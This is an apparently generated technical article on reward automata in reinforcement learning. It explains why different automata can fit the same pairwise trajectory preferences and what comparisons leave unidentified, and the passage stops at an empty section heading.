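# Why different reward automata can fit the same pairwise trajectory preferences

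## Reward automata and how comparisons constrain them

A reward automaton is a finite-state machine that scores behaviour. It reads a list of events one at a time, changing state and outputting a score that can depend on what happened earlier and in what order. Reward automata are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and they let engineers specify tasks that have several stages. An engineer can write the automaton by hand, or an algorithm can infer it from a person's judgments about which of two trajectories is better, where a trajectory is a record of what the agent did from start to finish. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experimental evidence that people find comparing trajectories easier than giving each one a number. But a single comparison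 carries little information, and several automata with different states and transitions can reproduce every answer in a finite set of comparisons and still differ on trajectories the person never saw.

### Rewards that depend on history

Standard reinforcement learning assumes a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation, the agent's action and the resulting situation. Many ordinary tasks violate this assumption. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to fetch coffee and then deliver it in an office laid out as a grid. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) traces a route through the same office in which the agent steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back, and then takes two steps down to the delivery point. The last step earns a reward of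 1. An agent that walks down without getting coffee makes the same last step between the same two squares but earns nothing, so a reward that depends only on the squares can't fit both cases.

The rule lacks memory, but here it needs very little. An automaton with one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee" is enough. Once the learning algorithm receives the automaton's state along with the agent's position, the reward is Markovian again and standard methods apply. The automaton's memory is finite, though, which limits the rewards a designer can express. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached some place. If the count has no upper bound, no finite automaton can store it.

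### States, transitions and outputs

The automaton does not read the raw trajectory. A labelling function first turns the steps of the trajectory into events such as "picked up key", and the resulting list is the event sequence. Two trajectories that produce the same event sequence get the same score, however different they look on video. (In most of the literature a label is a set of facts that hold at one step. Treating each possible set as a single symbol brings this back to one event per step.)

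A reward automaton consists of a finite set of states, one of which is the start state; a finite set of events; a transition function δ, which gives exactly one next state δ(q, e) for every state q and event e; and an output function. Every event sequence therefore leads from the start state to exactly one state.

A Moore machine has an output for each state, while a Mealy machine has one for each transition, so its output depends on both the current state and the incoming event. "Reward machine" is the usual name for a Mealy machine whose outputs are real numbers, and Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) define it that way in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a more general definition, in which the machine outputs a reward function at each step, and call the version that outputs numbers a simple reward machine. Both kinds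 of reward machine can express more than an automaton that only accepts or rejects a sequence. Hyde and Santos (2024) point out in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* that a task with complex rewards needs several accept-or-reject automata but only one reward machine.

### The key-and-door task

Suppose an agent has to open a locked door. The two relevant events are k, when the agent picks up the key, and d, when it tries the door. The intended automaton has three states. It begins in "start", moves to "has key" after k, and moves from there to "opened" after d. Trying the door without the key doesn't change the state. Only "opened" has a high score, and the automaton never leaves it.

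| State | Score of the state | Next state after k | Next state after d |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | low | has key | start |
| has key | low | has key | opened |
| opened | high | opened | opened |

Scoring a sequence by hand means following the table. In dk, the agent tries the door first and the automaton stays in "start". The agent then picks up the key and the automaton ends in "has key", so the score is low. In kd, the automaton moves to "has key" and then to "opened", so the score is high. In dkd, the automaton stays in "start" after the first event, then moves to "has key" and "opened". This sequence also scores high, because a failed first attempt does not lower the score. Since dk and kd contain the same two events, a score that only counted events would be the same for both.

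A Mealy machine for the same task has the same three states and transitions. It gives a reward of 1 on the transition from "has key" to "opened" and 0 on every other transition. The rewards along dk, kd and dkd then add up to 0, 1 and 1, respectively.

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use almost the same machine to train an agent in Minigrid, a library of small grid worlds. On their largest grid, 12 by 12, agents trained with the machine reached an average reward of 0.98, compared with 0.20 for the same learning algorithm without it.

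As of 2026, most uses resemble this one and involve grid worlds, simulated robots or robot planning. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward machines for key-and-door puzzles, for a Minecraft-like world in which the agent must gather wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond, and for simulated robot arms. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for a grid world, a simulated robot that handles a drawer, a window and a cube, and a 3D object-collecting task. Its language model produced a machine equivalent to the expert's in 114 of 120 runs. Outside simulation, the labelling function is a serious obstacle because real sensors misreport events and, as Parac, Nodari and colleagues stress, a learner that treats misreported events as correct learns the wrong machine. Reward machines are attractive because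 people can read them. A three-state table fits on an index card, whereas a neural network trained on the same comparisons has many parameters that are hard to interpret. *ARM-FM* reports that its generated machines are easy to interpret and modify. A reviewer might therefore hope to catch a mistaken objective by reading the machine before anyone trains an agent on it.

### Two models of what a comparison reports

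A comparison is a person's judgment that one trajectory is better than, worse than or as good as another. Learning an automaton from comparisons requires an assumption about how the person made them.

Under final-state scoring, each state of the automaton has a rank, and the person compares two trajectories by the ranks of the states in which they end. Rahmani and Fu (2025) use this model in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*. In their example, a bee robot pollinates a garden, and the owner most prefers that it pollinate the tulips first and at least one other kind of flower afterwards. The owner may also call two outcomes incomparable. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, instead assume that for any two sequences, either one is better or the two are equal. This simpler setting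 is the relevant one here.

Under summed scoring, the person judges a trajectory by G, the total reward collected on its transitions. This is the natural reading for a reward machine, and most work on learning rewards from comparisons uses it, with or without automata. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) includes a version in which an automaton replaces the person. This version adds up the values on the automaton's transitions, ranks trajectories by the total, and then discards the total.

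The scoring rule affects which automata fit. Suppose a person prefers kdk to kd. Under summed scoring, a one-state automaton that gives a reward of 1 for every event fits this preference, with totals of 3 and 2. Under final-state scoring, a one-state automaton can fit only ties, so this preference requires at least two states.

Moore and Mealy machines are interchangeable as devices that emit one output per step, as Hsiung and colleagues note, but converting between them can change how sequences compare when one machine scores the final state and the other sums rewards. The textbook conversion copies each state's output onto every transition that enters it. In the key-and-door automaton, with low as 0 and high as 1, this gives a reward of 1 for opening the door and another 1 for every later event, since each of those re-enters "opened". The totals are 1 for kd and 2 for kdk, although the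 original automaton scores the two sequences equally. A conversion that does preserve comparisons gives each transition the change in score, new state minus old. The rewards along a sequence then add up to the score of the last state minus the score of the start, so summed scoring can imitate final-state scoring without extra states. The reverse fails in general, because a machine that gives 1 for every k assigns ever higher totals to k, kk, kkk and so on, while scoring by final state allows only finitely many ranks when there are finitely many states.

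There is a second assumption to make, about error. With noiseless answers, the person always prefers the sequence with the higher score and declares a tie exactly when the scores are equal. With noisy answers, the scores only fix how likely each answer is. The standard choice for summed scoring is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))))

Equal totals give a probability of one half. In the key-and-door task, kd scores 1 more than dk, which gives a probability of 0.73, so a person who answered this way would favour the agent that never opened the door about 27 times in 100. With a gap of 5, the error rate falls below 1 in 100. Bewley and colleagues divide the gap by an adjustable temperature, which controls how random the modelled person's answers are. The formula above uses a temperature of 1. It has no separate outcome for a tie. *PrefMoE* (2026), a method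 for learning rewards from comparisons, records ties as 0.5, halfway between the two preferences.

The Bradley-Terry model treats answers as noisy and gives every answer some positive probability whatever the rewards are. No finite set of answers therefore strictly refutes any automaton, and a learner looks for rewards that make the answers probable. Bewley and colleagues consider both this criterion and a cruder one, which counts the preferences whose direction the model predicts wrongly and ignores their strength. The cruder criterion is close to the noiseless case, in which an automaton either reproduces an answer or does not.

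### Consistency and the candidate set

When answers are noiseless, an automaton is consistent with a set of comparisons if its scores reproduce every one of them, including ties. Running the automaton on both sequences in each pair and comparing the scores with the reported preference or tie checks this. Learners that observe rewards directly can use a stricter definition. Xu and colleagues, whose agent sees the reward at every step, call a machine consistent only if it outputs exactly those rewards in the same order. Comparisons can't support that definition because they give only a relation between two whole sequences.

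The candidate set contains all consistent automata within a stated limit, usually a maximum number of states. If the answers contradict one another (A over B, B over C, C over A), no automaton of any size fits. Otherwise, a large enough automaton always fits, because it can branch like a tree, with a separate state for every prefix of every compared sequence, and give each compared sequence whatever score the answers require. Adding states for sequences that were not compared produces more automata that fit, without end, so the candidate set needs a limit.

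A limit on the number of states does not by itself leave a single candidate. Suppose the data consist of one comparison, kd better than dk, under final-state scoring with at most three states. The intended automaton fits, but so does a two-state machine whose state depends only on the most recent event, with a high score after d and a low score after k. Unlike the intended automaton, the two-state machine gives a high score to d alone, so an agent trained on it could earn that score by trying a locked door. It also gives a low score to kdk, in which the agent picks up the key, opens the door, and then picks up the key again. Adding the comparison "kd better than d" rules out this machine, but other unintended automata still fit.

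Several reward automata can also fit the same data when the data are not comparisons. Hyde and Santos, who learn from observed rewards, note that many solutions may exist for any given set of trajectories, and they choose a smallest one. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) try to recover the machine behind an agent's behaviour and call the problem ill-posed because several machines could make the same behaviour optimal. Someone who has only comparisons has less information than Hyde and Santos. They do not see the reward values, and each comparison is between whole trajectories, with no indication of which event made the difference.

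For either of the two scoring models and a limit of n states, a finite set of comparisons D identifies the person's ranking if all automata in the candidate set rank every pair of event sequences the same way, including pairs not in D. A learner can then return any candidate without changing the ranking. Otherwise, the ranking is non-identifiable from D, and some of the returned automaton's rankings depend on the learner's rule for choosing among candidates. A stricter form of identifiability also requires the candidates to share their states, transitions and rewards. Whether they do depends on which differences between two automata are ignored.

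## When two automata count as the same reward

The diagram of a reward automaton doesn't determine which behaviour it rewards, and automata with different diagrams can reward exactly the same behaviour. Separating harmless differences from real ones requires three notions of sameness. The strictest allows two automata to differ only in the names of their states. A looser one requires them to give the same output on every event sequence, and the loosest requires only that they rank every pair of sequences the same way. The key-and-door automaton under final-state scoring, with low as 0 and high as 1, illustrates all three.

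### Renaming the states

If an engineer relabels "start", "has key" and "opened" as A, B and C, the automaton computes the same scores as before, because neither the transition function δ nor the output function λ depends on a state's name. Formally, two automata are identical up to renaming, or isomorphic, if a one-to-one matching ξ between their states pairs the two start states and satisfies

δ′(ξ(q), e) = ξ(δ(q, e)) and λ′(ξ(q)) = λ(q)

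for every state q and event e, where the primes mark the second automaton. This is essentially the definition that Peyrière (2021), in *Moore machines duality*, gives. Matched states have equal scores, and the same event always leads from matched states to matched states.

Names still matter to a human reader. Swapping the labels "start" and "has key" in the table would leave every score the same, but a reviewer would probably misread the machine.

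Hsiung and colleagues also define a weaker relation, in which two machines are "structurally identical" if their states can be matched so that the transitions agree, even if the scores differ. For example, suppose a machine has the same transitions as the intended key-and-door machine but scores 0 in "opened" and 1 in every other state. The two are structurally identical, but the new machine rewards an agent for leaving the door locked.

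### The same output on every sequence

Now add a redundant fourth state, which the automaton enters when the agent tries the door before picking up the key.

| State | Score | Next state after k | Next state after d |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | has key | tried door |
| tried door | 0 | has key | tried door |
| has key | 0 | has key | opened |
| opened | 1 | opened | opened |

This copy has four states and the original has three, so renaming states can't turn one into the other. The two machines are still output-equivalent, meaning they give every event sequence the same score, because "start" and "tried door" have the same score and each event leads from both of them to the same next state. The reward therefore doesn't depend on whether the agent tried the door too early, though a reviewer who saw the extra row might well conclude that it does.

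Minimisation removes such duplicates. It relies on an idea named after John Myhill and Anil Nerode: in a minimal automaton, two histories share a state exactly when no sequence of further events would lead to different scores. A sequence that does lead to different scores is called a distinguishing continuation. For example, the empty history and the history k both score 0, but adding d gives d, which scores 0, and kd, which scores 1, so they need separate states. The empty history and the history d have no distinguishing continuation, because a failed first attempt makes no difference to later scores, so they share a state.

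There are infinitely many continuations, but a finite procedure can decide whether any of them distinguishes two states. *A Congruence-based Perspective on Automata Minimization Algorithms* (2019) describes Moore's algorithm, which discards the states that no sequence reaches and then repeatedly refines a grouping of the rest. In the four-state copy every state is reachable, so the algorithm starts by grouping all four by score, with "opened" in one group and the other three in another. It then checks where each event leads. From "has key", d leads to "opened", while from "start" and "tried door" it leads back into the low-scoring group, so "has key" splits off. The next round splits nothing, because k takes both "start" and "tried door" to "has key" and d takes both to "tried door". The algorithm therefore merges these two states, which gives back the three-state automaton.

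With two possible scores, the process starts from two groups, and each useful round adds at least one. Since n states can form at most n groups, there are at most n − 2 useful rounds. Continuations of up to n − 2 events are therefore enough for an n-state automaton that only accepts or rejects, a bound that *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) lists among the known properties. For the four-state copy, there are seven such continuations: the empty one, k, d, kk, kd, dk and dd.

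Minimisation also has only one possible result. *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* (2013) records that, for Moore machines with any set of outputs, each way of assigning outputs to sequences has exactly one automaton, up to renaming of states, in which every state is reachable and no two states are redundant. This automaton is finite exactly when the histories fall into finitely many classes. One can therefore check whether two automata are output-equivalent by minimising both and looking for a renaming that turns one into the other.

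Carrasco and Yovine (2026), in *Minimality of Random Moore Automata under Prefix-Dependent Congruences*, prove that the chance of a random automaton having even one pair of redundant states goes to zero as the number of states grows, provided that the states do not all carry the same label and each has at least three events available. They point out that researchers who test a learning algorithm only on random automata will therefore rarely see how it handles duplicate states, which is often crucial to whether the algorithm is correct and terminates.

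### The same ranking of every pair

Comparisons show only how scores are ordered, so they cannot establish output-equivalence. Suppose the four-state copy scores −5 in its three low states and 10 in "opened". Every sequence then gets a different score than it does in the original, but every comparison has the same result. Two automata are order-equivalent if, for every pair of event sequences s and t, both score s higher, both score t higher, or both score them equally.

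Checking every pair of sequences directly would never end. A side-by-side run solves this, and Almeida, Moreira and Reis (2009), in *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages*, set out a version of it for automata that accept or reject. Start both machines together and record the pair of states they are in. From each new pair, follow every event in both machines and record any pair that has not come up before. If the machines have m and n states, there are at most m × n pairs, so the run has to stop. The machines are output-equivalent exactly when their outputs agree on every recorded pair. (A faster algorithm, which John Hopcroft and Richard Karp proposed in 1971, avoids much of this work by merging sets of states as it goes. Hsiung and colleagues use a variant of it to check the automata that their method learns.)

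For order-equivalence, the run stays the same and only the last step changes. Write λ₁ and λ₂ for the two output functions. The automata are order-equivalent exactly when there is one strictly increasing map f such that

f(λ₁(p)) = λ₂(q) for every recorded pair (p, q).

This is because every event sequence leads to some recorded pair, and every recorded pair comes from some sequence. If f exists, it preserves ties and the order of scores, so the machines give the same result on every comparison. If no such f exists, the machines order two of the recorded pairs differently, so they give different results when comparing the sequences that lead to those pairs.

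Running the original automaton next to the four-state copy with scores −5 and 10 gives four pairs out of a possible twelve:

| Shortest sequence to the pair | State in the original | State in the copy | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| no events | start | start | 0 and −5 |
| k | has key | has key | 0 and −5 |
| d | start | tried door | 0 and −5 |
| kd | opened | opened | 1 and 10 |

The map f(0) = −5, f(1) = 10 fits all four rows and is strictly increasing, so the machines are order-equivalent.

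Now take a machine with the original three states and transitions that gives partial credit, scoring 0.5 in "has key". In the run, both machines score 0 at the start, but after k the original scores 0 and the partial-credit machine scores 0.5. No map can send 0 to both 0 and 0.5, so the test fails. Comparing k with the empty sequence exposes the difference, because the original ranks them equally and the partial-credit machine ranks k higher. This could affect behaviour, since an agent that cannot reach the door has a reason to fetch the key only under the partial-credit machine. A diagram that shows only states and arrows would hide this difference, even though it would make the harmless four-state copy look different from the original.

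Order-equivalence compares two automata on all event sequences, while a looser notion compares them only on the sequences that a given environment can produce. Xu and colleagues prove that their learner recovers a machine equivalent to the true one in this looser sense.

### What a complete set of comparisons fixes

Suppose a person compares every pair of event sequences, reports ties, and makes no errors, and that their answers follow some reward automaton under final-state scoring. Then all automata consistent with those answers, once minimised, have the same states and transitions up to renaming. Their scores can differ only by a strictly increasing map.

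The proof applies the Myhill-Nerode idea to the person's answers instead of the scores. Two histories u and v are separable if, for some continuation w, the person does not report a tie between uw and vw. Separability depends only on the answers, not on any automaton.

Any consistent automaton can be minimised. In the minimal automaton, if u and v lead to the same state, then uw and vw also lead to the same state for every w and get the same score. Since the automaton is consistent, the person must have reported a tie each time, so u and v are not separable. If u and v lead to different states, then because the automaton is minimal, some w gives uw and vw different scores. The person cannot have reported a tie between them, so u and v are separable. The states therefore correspond one to one to the classes of histories that are not separable from each other.

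The answers also determine the transitions. The start state is the class of the empty history, and event e leads from the class of u to the class of ue. Any history in the class gives the same transition, because if some w separated ue from ve, then ew would already have separated u from v. Tied sequences must have equal scores and preferred sequences must have higher ones, so the scores of any two consistent automata are related by a strictly increasing map. Conversely, applying such a map to the scores changes no answer, so further comparisons cannot narrow the scores down.

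In the key-and-door task, complete comparisons reveal three classes of histories and two score levels. The two levels can be any numbers a < b.

The states and transitions come from the ties alone. Strict preferences only put the scores in order.

### Known scores and incomparable outcomes

Hsiung and colleagues define both output-equivalence, which they call exact equivalence, and order-equivalence, which they call order-respecting equivalence. They work with exact equivalence because it implies the other. From preferences alone, their learner gets a set of hypotheses that have the same structure and differ only in their outputs, much as in the theorem. It gets the numerical values by proposing an automaton for the teacher to check. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher returns a sequence that it scores wrongly, together with the correct score. For a target with n states and r possible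 scores, the learner needs at most n + r − 1 checks, or 4 for the key-and-door automaton.

The gap between the two definitions is narrower in their setting because the learner knows the finite set of possible scores in advance. If the person's ranking uses every score in that set, the only strictly increasing map from the set to itself leaves each score unchanged, so complete comparisons determine the numbers as well as their order. For example, if 0 and 1 are the only possible scores, the key-and-door automaton's scores cannot vary. They can vary if the set is unknown or contains more values than the ranking uses.

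In Rahmani and Fu's preference automaton, the ranks are labels rather than numbers, and a separate partial order relates them. Two such automata are equivalent if they encode the same preferences over all sequences, and the canonical automaton is the equivalent one with the fewest states. When any two outcomes are comparable, this definition of equivalence amounts to the order-respecting equivalence of Hsiung and colleagues.

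The definitions differ when some outcomes are incomparable. In the bee-robot example, the owner does not rank pollinating only tulips against pollinating two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids. Numerical scores cannot express this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Recording the pair as a tie would be a mistake. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C, but a person may strictly prefer A to C while finding both incomparable with B.

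The theorem still holds under this change as long as the person reports "incomparable" and "tie" as separate answers. The proof depends only on whether two sequences tie, and incomparable sequences do not. The side-by-side test now replaces the increasing map with a one-to-one matching of ranks that preserves their order in both directions.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

Ties are easy to lose, for instance if a form offers only "left" and "right". Suppose the person skips every pair that would be a tie, and the learner treats the skipped pairs as unknown. The four-state copy with scores 0 and 1 still reproduces every strict preference if the score for "tried door" is changed to −1, since "opened" still outranks everything else. The changed machine is also minimal with four states, because "tried door" now has its own score. So even unlimited strict preferences leave both three and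 four states possible, and the four-state machine penalises an agent that tries the locked door and stops there.

Unlimited data is the least realistic assumption, and a finite data set can leave unintended automata in the candidate set. The theorem also requires comparisons of sequences that the environment may never produce. Errors can also leave no automaton that fits, as in the key-and-door task, where a single wrong answer in an otherwise complete set contradicts the rest.

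The theorem depends on final-state scoring because its proof uses the fact that histories ending in the same state have the same score. Under summed scoring, such histories can have different totals, and the theorem fails. For example, a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for every event and a two-state machine that gives rewards of 1 and 2 alternately are both minimal, and both rank longer sequences above shorter ones and tie sequences of equal length.

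## What comparisons leave open about the size of rewards

Under final-state scoring, even complete and error-free comparisons fix an automaton's scores only up to a strictly increasing map. They show which of two outcomes is better (ordinal information) but not how much better it is (cardinal information). This doesn't affect the agent's best behavior in the original key-and-door automaton, which has only two score levels. Whatever the two numbers are, an agent does best by making the open door as likely as possible. With three levels, the best behavior can depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores, which the comparisons don't determine.

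### A sure outcome against a gamble

Suppose one automaton assigns scores of 0 to "start", 1 to "has key" and 10 to "opened". A second automaton has the same states and transitions but assigns 0, 9 and 10. The two are order-equivalent, so no comparison of event sequences can tell them apart.

Suppose the agent can choose between two routes. The long route always passes the key but leaves no time to reach the door, so its event sequence is k. On the icy shortcut, the agent gets both the key and the door (kd) half the time, and slips and gets neither the other half. The shortcut has an expected score of 5 under both automata, while the long route scores 1 under one and 9 under the other. An agent trained on the scores 0, 1, 10 therefore takes the shortcut, and an agent trained on 0, 9, 10 takes the long route.

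Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use an example to prove that noiseless comparisons can fail to identify the reward function. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one either loses 10 or wins some positive amount, with equal probability. If the win is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is better than the safe one. If the win is 9, it is worth −0.5, so it is worse. In both cases the person prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so these comparisons can't determine which action is better.

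These examples depend on chance. If the agent always starts from the same place and its actions have certain results, the ranking alone identifies the best sequence it can attain. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward partially identifiable when several rewards would produce the same data, even in unlimited quantity. They count this ambiguity as harmless for a given use if all those rewards lead to the same result. Most of the data sources they study are good enough for computing an optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons are the notable exception, because a ranking is not enough when the environment is random.

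The size of rewards also matters when one policy has to serve many situations and improving it in one makes it worse in another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two language models. One corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, and the other gives slightly better answers to two unrelated prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. The paper proves that no algorithm restricted to ordinal comparisons can always select the model its developer would most prefer. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows how much can be lost even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is an objective on which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the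 square root of the number of strategies the model can choose from.

Both papers restrict each comparison to a single prompt, but a person comparing event sequences has no such restriction, so the proofs don't apply directly. The restriction makes little difference under final-state scoring, though, because comparing every sequence with every other still leaves the two routes above undecided. Comparisons between gambles would resolve this, since Skalse and colleagues show that they determine total rewards up to a positive factor and an added constant.

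### Summed scoring and the number of states

Under summed scoring, comparisons do not always determine even how many states the machine has, as in the example with alternating rewards. To see how this affects behaviour, take a task with a single event, a. A flat machine has one state and gives a reward of 1 for every a. A stepped machine gives 1 for the first a, moves to another state, and gives 2 for every a after that.

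| Number of a's | Total, flat machine | Total, stepped machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| n (at least 1) | n | 2n − 1 |

Suppose each trajectory consists of some number n of the same event, a. A flat reward machine gives 1 for every a, while a stepped machine gives 1 for the first a and 2 for each later one. Both totals rise with n, so the two machines rank every pair of trajectories the same way. The stepped machine needs more than one state, because its reward for a depends on whether an a has already occurred. If an agent can choose between one a for certain and an even gamble between no a's and two, both options have an expected reward of 1 under the flat machine. Under the stepped machine, the certain option is still worth 1, but the gamble has an expected reward of 1.5.

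A machine that gives a reward of 1 for each of the first N − 1 a's and 2 for each later a also ranks sequences by length, but needs N states. Since N can be any positive integer, complete, error-free comparisons place no upper limit on the number of states.

Comparisons do give some information about the size of rewards when the rewards are summed, though. Suppose there is a second event, b, and the learner knows that the machine has one state. If the person judges ten a's and one b equally good, then b earns ten times as much as a. Comparisons of other mixtures work the same way, and together they determine all the rewards of a one-state machine up to a common positive factor. This method doesn't work with final-state scoring, because nothing accumulates when an event repeats.

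In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a much stronger result, which at first seems to contradict the flat and stepped machines. They consider rewards that depend on the current state and action and are multiplied by a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5 for each step of delay. If two such rewards order all infinite sequences of states and actions the same way, their totals can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant.

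The theorem needs the word "all". It covers sequences in which any state can follow any other, including ones that a particular environment rules out. Skalse and Abate point out that the conclusion can fail when only some sequences are possible. In a tree-shaped environment, where the agent never returns to an earlier state and earns nothing more once it reaches the end of a branch, one can stretch the totals at will without disturbing their order. An automaton's memory imposes similar limits. The stepped machine never gets back to its start state after an a, so it never produces the sequences that would expose the change in rate. (The example also uses finite sequences without discounting, which the theorem doesn't cover.)

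### What noisy answers add

Oddly, a person who makes mistakes can give away more than one who doesn't. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate measures the gap between two totals. If p is the long-run share of answers that favour A over B, solving the model's formula for the gap gives

G(A) − G(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

*Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) uses this inversion to turn choice probabilities into differences in reward. For the sequences aa and a, the rewards differ by 1 in the flat machine and by 2 in the stepped machine, so the person favours aa 73% of the time with the first and 88% with the second. The same formula also distinguishes final scores of 0, 1, 10 from final scores of 0, 9, 10. The person picks "has key" over "start" 73% of the time if the middle score is 1, and almost always if it is 9.

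This calculation assumes a known temperature. If the temperature is unknown, doubling it and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Knox and colleagues also note. The data then determine rewards only up to a common positive factor. They can still distinguish the flat machine from the stepped one, because the gap between aa and a equals the gap between a and the empty sequence in the flat machine, but is twice that gap in the stepped machine. A common factor also doesn't change which gamble is best.

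The form of the noise is a much bigger assumption. If a person gets one comparison in ten wrong, whatever the difference in reward, and flips a coin on ties, every choice frequency is 90%, 50% or 10%. We can't infer from these frequencies how much better the preferred trajectory is. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons rely on the precise form of the noise. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that assuming the wrong link function, the curve that relates reward gaps to choice probabilities, can bias the inferred rewards. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) raises the same concern about people who do not follow Bradley-Terry. Zhao and colleagues find that their impossibility result persists under one form of Bradley-Terry noise.

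Whitfill and Slocum raise a simpler objection, which seems hard to answer. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the choice frequencies are about the same, the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same value. But the frequencies measure how easy a choice is, not necessarily how important it is. Whitfill and Slocum also asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better of two answers, across more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts clustered more tightly, with thinner tails, than the model implies.

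Even if the model is right, a learner has to estimate the frequencies, and real preference datasets typically contain each pair only once. An automaton eases this problem a little because many pairs can depend on the same few transitions, so a learner that already has the right states can pool their answers. Large gaps are still hard to measure. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 9 produces about one dissenting answer in 8,100 and a gap of 10 about one in 22,000, so telling them apart takes tens of thousands of answers.

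### A constant for every event

Some changes to the rewards don't affect comparisons, noisy or noiseless, because they cancel out in every pair the person sees. The simplest is adding a constant c to the reward on every transition. This adds cL to the total for a sequence of length L, so if the two sequences in each pair have the same length, the difference between their totals stays the same.

In the key-and-door reward machine, adding 1 to every transition raises the total of kd from 1 to 3 and that of dk from 0 to 2. The gap is still 1, and every comparison between trajectories of equal length has the same result. But the total of dddkd, in which the agent tries the locked door three times before fetching the key, rises from 1 to 6. It originally tied with kd and now scores twice as much, so an agent trained on the altered machine has a reason to keep trying the locked door.

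Knox and colleagues give an example in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 points are added to each step's reward, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. They saw this effect in grid worlds where episodes could end early. Learning under summed scoring performed catastrophically there until they added a workaround. Adding a constant to each step's reward doesn't change the best plan when all episodes have the same length, which may be one reason researchers often fix the length of tasks.

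When all trajectories have the same length, comparisons leave the rewards even less constrained. Drago and colleagues find one free constant for each step of the episode, so adding 3 to every reward at the first step and subtracting 7 from every reward at the second changes no comparison. To represent these changes, an automaton would generally need extra states that track the step number.

Knox and colleagues think the underlying mistake is to assume that people judge behaviour by adding up rewards. They propose that people instead judge a segment by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Preferences can then reveal a constant added to the reward at each step whenever it changes which actions are best. They prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons, with or without noise, identify a reward with the right optimal policies. In a delivery game, regret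 also predicted 1,812 preferences from 50 people better than summed reward did. However, judging by regret is more demanding because people have to recognise good play.

### Moving reward between transitions

Another hidden change leaves behaviour alone and alters only how the machine reads. Assign a number P(q) to each state q and replace the rewards by

r′(q, e) = r(q, e) + P(δ(q, e)) − P(q).

The reward for each transition increases by the P of the state it enters and decreases by the P of the state it leaves. As in the conversion from state scores to rewards, the P values of the intermediate states cancel, so the total for a sequence changes by the P of the last state minus the P of the start state. If the person compares only complete episodes, and all the states in which episodes can end have the same P, then every total changes by the same amount and the person's answers would be the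 same, no matter how many comparisons they made.

For example, suppose a key-and-door episode ends only when the door is open or the agent gives up before taking the key. Suppose also that P is 5 for "has key" and 0 for the other two states.

| Transition | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| start to has key (k) | 0 | 5 |
| has key to opened (d) | 1 | −4 |
| all others | 0 | 0 |

An episode that opens the door still totals 1, and one in which the agent gives up still totals 0. Because complete episodes have the same totals as before, the best choices are also the same, including choices between gambles. But the altered machine gives a large bonus for taking the key and a penalty for opening the door, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the objective is backwards. That conclusion would be correct if episodes could also end in "has key", for instance because time ran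 out, since stopping there would total 5 and opening the door only 1.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this change potential shaping, and Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it preserves optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories leave only two things undetermined: potential shaping with the same P at every starting state, and the rewards on transitions that the agent can never reach. They use infinite, discounted trajectories, so the formula multiplies the next state's P by the discount factor, and the contribution of P shrinks to zero further along the trajectory. Comparisons of fragments rule out potential shaping if the fragments can start anywhere and have any length, including zero, because the person can then compare a single transition with an empty fragment.

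Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is for. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observes that a learner can imitate someone without knowing their true preferences, but needs to know them if its purpose is to find out what the person wants.

The stepped machine can be built from the flat one by doubling its reward, adding a separate state for histories that contain at least one a, and setting P to −1 in that state and 0 at the start. The first a then earns 2 − 1 = 1 and every later one earns 2. The two machines rank gambles differently only because an episode may contain no a's. If every complete episode contains at least one, the totals for n a's are n on the flat machine and 2n − 1 on the stepped one. The two machines then give the same ranking of gambles, and noisy answers of unknown temperature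 cannot distinguish them.

### Automata that only pass or fail

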